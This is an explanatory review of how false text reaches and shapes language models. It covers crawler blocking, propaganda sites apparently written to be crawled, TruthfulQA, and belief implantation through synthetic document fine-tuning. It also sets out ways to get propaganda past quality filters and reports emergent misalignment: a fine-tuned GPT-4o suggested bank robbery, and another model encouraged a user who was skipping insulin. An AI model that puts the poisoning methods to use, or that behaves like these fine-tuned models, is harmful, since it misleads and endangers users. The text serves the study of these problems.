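Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023.

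The most important crawler for training data is Common Crawl's CCBot. In May 2025, 48 percent of the reputable sites blocked it, compared with 3 percent of the misinformation sites. Suppose that without blocking, a crawl would collect 1,000 pages from reputable sites and 100 from misinformation sites. If every site has the same number of pages and CCBot obeys the blocks, it would instead collect about 520 and 97. The misinformation sites' share would rise from 9 to 16 percent without their publishing anything new.

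The effect could be much smaller. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't examine training data, and developers can license articles directly from publishers. Some sites also block AI crawlers regardless of the rules in their robots.txt files. When the researchers identified themselves as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 25 percent of reputable sites and 26 percent of misinformation sites blocked them. Older crawls still contain years of journalism published before the blocking began, so the loss should be greatest for recent events. That makes new conspiracy theories harder to rebut, but matters little for astrology or moon landing conspiracy theories.

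### False text written to be crawled

Propagandists can also publish false text so that models will learn from it. The clearest suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. A French government agency exposed over 190 of its sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model whose developers excluded the network from their data. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that its main purpose was apparently to get into training data, since it did little to attract human readers.

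Whether this works is disputed. In a 2025 audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. But the prompts in such audits are about known falsehoods, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. It also doesn't show that the chatbots learned the stories in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can find the same articles while answering.

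The network is also small compared with the web. Even if Common Crawl had collected all 3.6 million articles, they would have made up at most about one in 10,000 of the pages it added in a year, and removing duplicates would have reduced that further. However, the network's share of the text on a particular subject matters more than its share of the whole. If hardly anyone else has written about an invented scandal in a small country, the network may supply most of the text about it. The threat is therefore most plausible for obscure claims and for languages with little text online. Propagandists could easily get more of their text past the filters by rewriting it in the style of an encyclopedia, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did with ordinary pages.

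### Machine-written falsehoods

Models can add to the problem without anyone intending it. If someone publishes a chatbot's article on natural remedies without correcting its mistakes, a later crawl may collect it for the next model. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues warn that this could become a loop, especially as some misinformation sites already publish machine-written text and few of them block crawlers, but they didn't measure it. C4 shows only that training data included machine-made text before chatbots became popular, since it contained patents that Google had translated automatically.

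Quality filters may make this worse. The DCLM filter was trained partly on machine-written answers as examples of good text, so it could favour chatbot-written pages. Removing duplicates won't help much, because a model can word the same false claim differently every time.

### Pages a model reads while answering

Many chatbots can search the web. The system adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A page about a false cure could affect an answer on the day it appears, even if no developer ever trains on it. That influence ends when the search stops returning the page, whereas text that a model learned in training can keep affecting its answers after the page has gone.

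Cleaning a training corpus doesn't change the pages that a search returns, but blocking by websites affects both training data and search results. In May 2025, 45 percent of the reputable news sites blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when people ask ChatGPT a question, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the misinformation sites. To find out where a false answer came from, a researcher can ask the same question with search turned off. If the model still gives the false answer, it can produce that answer without search results.

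## How training on false text produces false answers

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus. If many documents give a false answer to a question, a model that sometimes gives that answer will score better than one that never does.

### The penalty for being right too often

Suppose many documents contain the words "If you smash a mirror, you will have". In 30 percent of them the next words are "seven years of bad luck", and in the rest they are "a mess to clean up". Let *q* be the share of documents with the false ending (0.3) and *p* the probability the model gives to that ending. For simplicity, treat each ending as one token and ignore all others. The model's penalty is −log *p* on a document with the false ending and −log(1 − *p*) on one with the true ending, so its average penalty is

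*L*(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. The curve rises on both sides of that point, so the penalty is lowest when the model gives the superstition a probability of 30 percent.

| Probability given to the false ending | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 |
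| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.64 |

A model that almost never repeated the superstition would have more than twice the penalty of one that repeated it as often as the documents do. The penalty formula does not take into account which ending is true.

The answers a user sees also depend on how the system uses the probabilities to choose words. If it picks endings at random according to their probabilities, 30 percent of its answers will be false. If it always picks the most probable ending, none of its answers will be false, but all of them would be false if *q* were 0.6.

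The share *q* also depends on all the text before the prompt. The superstition is a more likely ending in a column about omens than in an article about glass, so a good model gives it a higher probability in the column.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) gave the first well-known demonstration of this problem in *TruthfulQA*. They called a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the text the model learned from. By contrast, when they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A model that predicts its training text better should make fewer mistakes of that kind but repeat more imitative falsehoods.

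TruthfulQA tests this with 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Just over half were left after the researchers tried a larger set on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, so the scores do not measure how often models are wrong in general. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. Claims true only within a belief system, such as that Libras are friendly, counted as false.

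The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions. A single human participant, who answered 250 of the questions and could use the internet, was truthful on 94 percent. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21 percent for the model and 87 percent for the participant.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models may have looked truthful because their answers contained so little. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't give an evasive answer. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the results. The larger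 models' errors therefore came mostly from the misconceptions and not from the way the questions were written.

The trend with size has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve as they grow. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had found a similar reversal on six of eleven other tasks where larger models had done worse. The formula for the penalty has not changed, so the cause must be something else. Larger models may be better at working out what kind of document a question belongs to, and may treat a plain question as the start of a factual text. Chat models also score well above base models of similar general ability, so post-training helps a great deal.

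Turner and Kurzeja found that a program could do well on the multiple-choice version of the benchmark without seeing the questions, for example by picking the odd one out among the answers. The benchmark's creators replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then showed that even in this version, a simple classifier could pick out the true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy from six surface features of each answer, such as its length and how many negations it contains. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones, and the classifier's accuracy is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026. The leaderboard, however, measures answers to the questions themselves.

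A language model given only the answers scored 83 percent. This is weaker evidence of a flaw in the test, because a model can use accurate information about mirrors to reject "you will have seven years of bad luck" without the question. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 questions on which their six features hardly help. TruthfulQA is still in the standard test suites, but a high score is now weak evidence that a model is free of common misconceptions.

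### Scattered errors and consistent ones

If models only copied the frequencies in their corpus, they would be equally likely to answer a question rightly or wrongly when the corpus contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers to it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether they are. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an error. Some models trained on random errors, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11. Others trained on a single false rule applied to every problem of a type, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

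Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for a problem, and measured

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each wrong solution)]

A model that reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score 50 percent. The table shows this share for models of four sizes. It also shows their results on the usual pairwise test, which measures how often a model gives the correct solution a higher average probability per token than one wrong solution.

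| Weights in the model | Share, random errors | Pairwise test, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models modestly favoured the correct solution, giving it 59.0 percent of the probability. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus of a different design gave it 59.4 percent. The smaller models gave correct solutions a low share because they were poor at mathematics and put some of their probability on wrong solutions that had never appeared in the corpus, not because they favoured errors.

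When the false rule was consistent, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. Its share was slightly below 50 percent, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

The pairwise test makes the advantage look three or four times as large as it is. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions to a problem are wrong, but can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. It assigns a probability of 50 percent to the correct solution and about 4 percent to each error. The model has only copied the frequencies, but it passes the pairwise test every time because the correct solution is far more probable than any one error.

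This problem also undermined Krestnikov's original explanation. Predicting text well is a way of compressing it, since predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Correct solutions all follow from a few rules, whereas a model has to store random errors one by one. Perhaps, then, training favours the truth because it compresses better. If so, false rules that take more storage should lose more probability to the truth. Krestnikov tested false multiplication rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 extra numbers. In the 86-million-weight model, the correct solution's share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, so it did not rise. Mixing two false rules instead of using one raised the pairwise score from 47 to 79 percent, but left the share at about 48. Krestnikov took that increase as support for the compression explanation in the first version of the paper, from March 2026, but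 withdrew the claim in the revised version.

The rule with a single stored number is an exception to the general pattern. It is consistent, yet the correct solution beat it in models of every size. The rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

Whether the model can predict the error from the problem seems to matter more. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion weights gave the correct solution 54 to 57 percent of the probability when the errors were random. When a digit in the problem determined which of about ten errors appeared, they gave it 43 to 45 percent. Even then, the correct solution got more probability than the particular error in the corpus, so the lower share may mean only that the models' predictions were less certain.

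### What this suggests about a false doctrine

Astrology is somewhat consistent, like a false rule applied the same way each time. It assigns fixed traits to twelve signs, and astrologers repeat them, so a model can predict much of a Scorpio's horoscope. Krestnikov's results suggest that training won't weaken such a doctrine merely because it is false. Whether a model learns to favour it then depends on how often it appears in the training text. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, the smallest model favoured the false rule in 72 percent of comparisons. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90 percent.

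When falsehoods contradict one another, each takes probability from the others as well as from the truth. Suppose 40 percent of the documents about an assassination give the official account, and the other 60 percent are evenly divided among four rival plots. A model that copies these frequencies assigns a probability of 40 percent to the official account and 15 percent to each plot. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will repeat the official account, even though most of the documents contradict it. There are usually more wrong answers than right ones, so this may be one reason why models often seem to favor the truth.

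Arithmetic may still be a poor guide to how models learn doctrines. In most of Krestnikov's corpora, nothing outside the false solutions depended on whether the rule was true, while a web corpus contains astronomy, medicine and statistics that conflict with astrology. When Krestnikov added checks that linked the false rule to other kinds of problem, models chose the correct solution in 60 to 71 percent of pairs. That result is encouraging but tentative, because only the pairwise test covered this case. Believers can also adapt a real doctrine to contrary evidence, as the astrologer does when she explains a failed prediction, whereas a rule of algebra is fixed.

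The result for consistent errors also holds outside mathematics. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing each name with another, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text chose the original over the altered version in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

The other important difference is that Krestnikov gave correct and incorrect solutions the same format and style. On the web, astronomers and astrologers usually write in different styles, and a model could use the style to predict what comes next.

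### Truthful and untruthful characters

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group writers by shared features. No single source is right about everything, but reliable sources may have features in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to treat reliable sources as one truthful persona and unreliable sources as another. It would then infer which persona is likely to be writing when it is given a question, and answer as that persona would.

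They first checked whether Alpaca, an early chatbot model, represents such a character before it starts to answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state after reading a TruthfulQA question, whether its answer would be truthful. At best, the classifier was right about 70 percent of the time. Always guessing "untruthful" would have been right roughly 60 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that Alpaca represents such a character.

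In their second experiment, they trained Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on 164 others. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality provides no information about whether one cold day disproves global warming. Even so, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 percent according to human raters. Training on false answers instead reduced the shares to 10 and 7 percent. Training on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

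A simpler explanation is that the model learned to say no, which is often the correct reply in TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues therefore also tested it on a separate set of 83 misconceptions. Training on true answers raised the score on this set from 54 to 59 percent, within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. The evidence that models learn a general tendency to answer falsely is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn a general tendency to answer truthfully.

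To find out where such characters could come from, researchers trained small models on equations by invented writers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, for example addition and subtraction. In one corpus, some writers were truthful about nearly every operator and another writer about almost none. When the model trained on this corpus was tested on an operator it had never seen a new writer use, it gave true answers if that writer had been truthful about other operators and false answers if not. In another corpus, each of the main writers was right about different operators. The model trained on that corpus often gave false answers even for the most truthful new writer. It had seen every true answer during training, but no group of writers had been truthful across the operators, which would have connected those answers.

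The model's internal state also contained both the true and the false answer, no matter which writer the equation came from. If large models work the same way, post-training only has to change which of the two answers they give, without teaching them new facts. That would explain why a small amount of post-training has such a large effect. But each invented writer had a label, while a model trained on web text has to infer the writer from the text.

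Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reduced the idea to a claim they could calculate with: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first falsehood can better predict the second. In their simplified corpus, each text has two statements, and a share *ρ* of the texts are entirely true while the rest contain random answers. When there are very many possible answers, recognising which kind of text it is reading lowers the model's penalty on the second statement by

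−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*)

This comes to 0.69 if half the texts are true and 0.06 if 99 percent are. So distinguishing true texts from false ones helps a model most when its corpus contains plenty of both. Small models trained on such texts first memorised the individual facts and only later began to represent whether a text was true.

The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that accurately reports two cancelled meetings would count as clustered falsehood.

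In their simplified corpus, "true" also means the most common answer in training. If most documents repeat a myth, the model would classify the myth as true. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) states in its subtitle that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. A model that recognises reliable writers by their style could mistake well-written pseudoscience for science, as the quality filters do.

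### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn from experience which sources are useful, and then absorb more of their content. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two stages, using a model with 2.8 billion weights.

The first stage trained the model on statements that a code name such as "xyz" stands for a famous person such as Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random strings that labeled its source. Statements from the reliable source always matched the answers, and those from the unreliable source never did. For example, if a statement from the reliable source identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

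In the second stage, the model read only statements from both sources about new code names, with no questions or answers to check them against. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it about these names. Its answers matched the reliable source's statements more often than the unreliable source's, although both sets of statements were equally consistent with the answers counted as correct. The labels had no meaning beforehand, so the first stage of training must have changed how much the model learned from each source, as well as what it knew.

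The difference was small, but it appeared in several families of models and grew with model size. It shrank when each weight update used more examples. In another version, the label matched the source's reliability only 95 percent of the time. The model then relied more on the label than on whether an individual statement fitted the answers, as a reader might accept a mistake from a trusted newspaper.

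When the researchers asked directly for the person behind a code name, the model did better with names from a new source than with names from the reliable one. They could not explain this, but it suggests that the model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. They used only artificial data, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in ordinary pretraining. If it holds for real text, developers could use it by labelling their sources.

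A source counted as reliable in this experiment if it helped the model predict other text. Accurate sources often do that, but so do sources that agree with one another. Websites that all repeat the same conspiracy theory would help a model predict one another's pages, so the model might learn to treat them as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison models in this way.

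Models also weigh sources that appear in their prompts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgment. The reversal looks more like the second problem, since the models ranked the sources sensibly until repetition overrode the ranking. If repetition has a similar effect during training, reworded copies of a conspiracy theory that remain after duplicates are removed could outweigh the poor reputation of the sites that publish them.

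## Whether a learned falsehood spreads to reasoning and decisions

A model that calls the moon landings a hoax when asked may have learned only to give that answer. To test whether models also use such claims in reasoning and decisions, researchers deliberately train a false claim into a model, then give it tasks where the claim is relevant but unmentioned.

### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, or further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds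 of document that world might contain, such as textbooks and news articles, wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and revised them. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, as in pretraining.

They tested how deep the belief went in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the claim when asked to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Second, they challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Third, they examined how the model represented the claim internally, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state,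 which they had trained to separate true statements from false ones on other subjects.

Except for the most far-fetched claims, the models generally used the implanted falsehoods in their work, defended them in debate with details from the invented world, and represented them more like true statements than false ones. When a claim was only in the model's instructions, without any training, it also affected the model's work, but the model often dropped it when challenged. A stricter probe, trained specifically to spot implanted falsehoods, could still detect most of them, though not the most plausible.

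Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken belief in the six false claims that Slocum and colleagues tested in Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. They asked it for up to 30 steps of thought, told it to think as if it had a full working day, and forced it to reason for fixed lengths of up to 1,200 tokens. In one case the model noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F. Stanovich makes a similar point about people with contaminated mindware. However, 1,200 tokens is only about 900 words, and beyond that length the model repeated itself. A stronger model might make better use of longer reasoning.

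Models did not consistently hold to learned claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. It used this law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the error. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs may be a kind of role-play or may depend on context, and the gravity model seems to be an example.

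### What makes a falsehood take hold

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. They started with poor ones that contradicted the invented world, stated the claim vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names, then had a model fix one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent or more direct strengthened the belief a great deal, while making them look realistic had much less effect. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody.

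This seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn more from reliable sources, but in that experiment an earlier stage of training had shown the model which source was accurate. Here every document supported the same claim, so the model had no reason to distinguish between sources.

The researchers compared 40,000 paraphrases of a single description with 40,000 documents written from many different prompts. Variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but it greatly increased the model's use of the claim in answering indirect ones. This is a concern for web text, where many retellings of a conspiracy theory survive the removal of duplicates.

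A claim's plausibility to the model before training also mattered. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well training instilled the claim. A false remedy for an obscure illness should therefore be easier to instill than the claim that the Earth is flat.

Slocum and colleagues point out that all these claims were isolated facts, not connected systems of belief. Astrology, for example, includes excuses for its failed predictions, and their experiments can't show whether such excuses would help an implanted doctrine persist. The training was also far more concentrated than pretraining, because half the documents concerned a single claim and none argued against it.

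### False answers with mostly correct decisions

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that a model can give a false answer almost every time and still rarely act on it. They trained eight open models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same text with the true capitals.

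The models then played a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model doesn't see the board, but answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the seven answers, so any change in the picks must come from the model's answers. The table shows the results for five of the eight models.

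| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False picks, true training | False picks, false training | Correct picks, true training | Correct picks, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
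| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

Across all eight, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time when asked directly. In the game, training on the falsehood raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The rules of the game explain part of this gap. Only four of the seven questions separate Paris from Berlin, and Berlin can beat Paris only if the model gives the Berlin answer to at least three of them, or to two if the tie-break favours Berlin. But even on a single one of these questions, the smallest model favoured the Berlin side on only 42 percent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 percent after truthful training. The training statements were also short and built from templates, so they had little of the variety that made the beliefs in the cake experiment spread.

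False training lowered Gemma's accuracy by 26.4 points but raised its false picks by only 10.3, so someone checking its decisions for the planted falsehood would have missed most of the errors it caused. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, combining them can lead to a third answer, such as Madrid.

The opposite gap also appeared, with models passing the direct check but changing their decisions. With only 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, where each case was one country in one training run. Tian and Rizoiu ran 375 games on those 15 cases. In 26 games, the pick changed from the true capital to the false one, compared with about three expected from ordinary differences between two truthfully trained models. The direct check records only which capital is more probable, so it did not show that the true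 capital in these cases had gone from being vastly more probable than the false one to only about 1.2 times as probable per token.

### Restoring the fact but not the decisions

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to correct the models. Further training on text that left out the affected countries did not help, and in one experiment the number of prompts that drew a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements did restore the direct answers. After it, models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of comparisons.

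In the game, however, the corrected models picked the right city 10.8 percent of the time, slightly less than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Models that received the same extra training but were never trained on the falsehoods did so 88.4 percent of the time.

The corrected models' answers led to the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the models were not still relying on the old falsehood. They answered yes about half the time, whether or not yes was correct, which means their answers had become almost random. The correction itself seems to have contributed. Compared with further training on unrelated text, it lowered the game scores of the previously misled models by 27 to 72 points more than those of the other models. The damage therefore looks more like a lost ability to use the facts than a surviving false belief.

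These results come from three runs of one model under the harshest form of false training. In another version, the false statements appeared beside the true ones, as they would on the web. Accuracy then fell from 88.8 percent before correction to 82.7 percent after it, and the misled models did not consistently do worse than the others. Other methods of correction may also avoid the problem.

### A story that outlived its number

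Real misinformation usually comes as a story. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced various kinds of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2 percent of the total. They then gave each of three trained copies 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

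Of the 36 answers, 15 stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 after training on neutral text and 3 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Ten of the 12 requests never mentioned arson, and 13 of the 15 statements came in response to these. The counts for the three copies were 5, 2 and 8, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Only 7 of the 15 misleading answers gave the false figure, 183. Others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the misleading answers. The researchers rewrote the passages to vary the number and the story separately. When the passages described arrests for arson but gave the correct number, 24, 58 percent of answers still claimed there had been arrests for arson. When the passages gave 183 but correctly described charges, no answers made that claim, though 42 percent repeated the number.

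People also tend to remember the gist of what they read longer than an exact figure, and researchers find that false explanations of an event are especially hard to correct. A developer who checks a model's individual facts could therefore miss the most important part of a conspiracy theory, its account of who caused what.

The number 183 also kept influencing the models' answers after they had mostly stopped giving it. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, then checked whether the answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. As training went on, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text produced 68 wrong results, so the posts account for only part of the error.

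### Whether one falsehood brings others

Rizeq found that students who believe in the paranormal are also more likely to believe in conspiracies. A model trained on one false doctrine might similarly become more credulous in general. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) found some sign of this in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, where the effect of training on certain conspiracy theories partly spread to others. No one seems to have tested this carefully in recent models by implanting a single conspiracy theory and measuring belief in the rest.

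The closest recent evidence comes from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), which trained copies of GPT-4.1 on answers to the same 100 questions about food safety. One copy learned accurate answers, another learned pseudoscience, and a third learned accurate information written in the style of a wellness magazine, with food described as pure or compromised. A language model then scored each copy's answers on other topics from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

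| Topic | Score before training | Change, accurate answers | Change, accurate answers in a wellness voice | Change, pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | .10 | −.05 | +.48 | +.88 |
| Science | .06 | −.03 | +.24 | +.91 |
| History | .11 | −.06 | +.38 | +.87 |
| Hiring | .16 | −.12 | +.46 | +.77 |
| Control questions | .34 | −.27 | +.27 | +.59 |

Training on a hundred answers about food was enough to change what the model wrote about history and hiring. The copy of the model trained on pseudoscience agreed with claims that challenged mainstream views, whether they came from the left or the right, much as people with a strong conspiracy mentality do. It also encouraged users who had dangerous delusions. When a user described skipping insulin in the belief that blocked chakras cause diabetes, it wrote about the pancreas remembering its "true ancient function".

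These scores probably exaggerate the change in belief. Scores on the control questions also changed a lot, so the scoring model may have reacted partly to a mystical writing style. The copy trained on pseudoscience also scored 16 points lower on school mathematics, which suggests general damage. The copy trained on the wellness voice is more worrying because it kept its general abilities and learned nothing false, yet it challenged delusions less. Well-written health marketing could therefore make a model more credulous even if every sentence in it is accurate.

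Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that training a model on an invented reality can also make it more likely to treat unrelated fiction as real, which they call reality drift. Their synthetic documents described a world with its own companies and people. After training on them, Qwen3-14B's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 to 55 percent. It reached only 25 percent when they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model. Tagging each document, as in the cake experiment, also removed most of the drift. Much of the drift therefore seems to be a side effect of training a finished chat model on such documents, and false text in pretraining might cause less.

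### Learning a character from narrow examples

Models may generalise in this way because they infer what sort of writer would produce the training text. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on outdated bird names unexpectedly took on a nineteenth-century outlook in answers unrelated to birds. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) likewise describes models that learned facts from a particular century and then reasoned as if they were living in it. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to support certain sports teams shifted some of its political answers.

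This fits the proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models group writers into truthful and untruthful characters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a broader version, the persona selection model, in which a language model learns during pretraining to infer who is writing and continue as that person. For example, it could infer that someone who uses the bird names of 1850 probably also thinks of the telegraph as new.

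The inferred character can be malicious. Betley and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

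Wang and colleagues also found a pattern in the model's internal state that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. This is good evidence that a shared character accounts for much of the effect, at least in GPT-4o. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of such broad effects as contested, and notes that different training produces different misconduct. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice recommend harmful things.

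The effect is also less common than the early results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both runs. When misalignment appeared, the models had already learned 93 percent of the task on average, so stopping training early usually prevented it. However, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the better a model learns an undesirable behaviour, the more that behaviour spreads to new subjects, and that adjusting the usual training settings generally can't reduce the spread without also reducing the learning.

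Mixing in ordinary text also weakens the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that of six models trained on bad advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, only one became significantly misaligned. Graham and colleagues tried the same proportion with models they had trained on politically slanted answers about economics. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift on other topics, while the right-leaning one lost most of it. Contaminated text makes up much less than half of a web corpus, so these experiments probably overstate its effect in pretraining.

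### Stating a falsehood and accepting it

A model can learn to state a falsehood without coming to represent it as true, and this appears to affect its behavior elsewhere. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on a false outcome for each of 12 recent events. In one version, the training answers came from a model told to assert the false outcome. In the other, they came from a model that had read a coherent account of a world where that outcome was true. Both versions taught the model to state the falsehood, and neither contained anything openly harmful.

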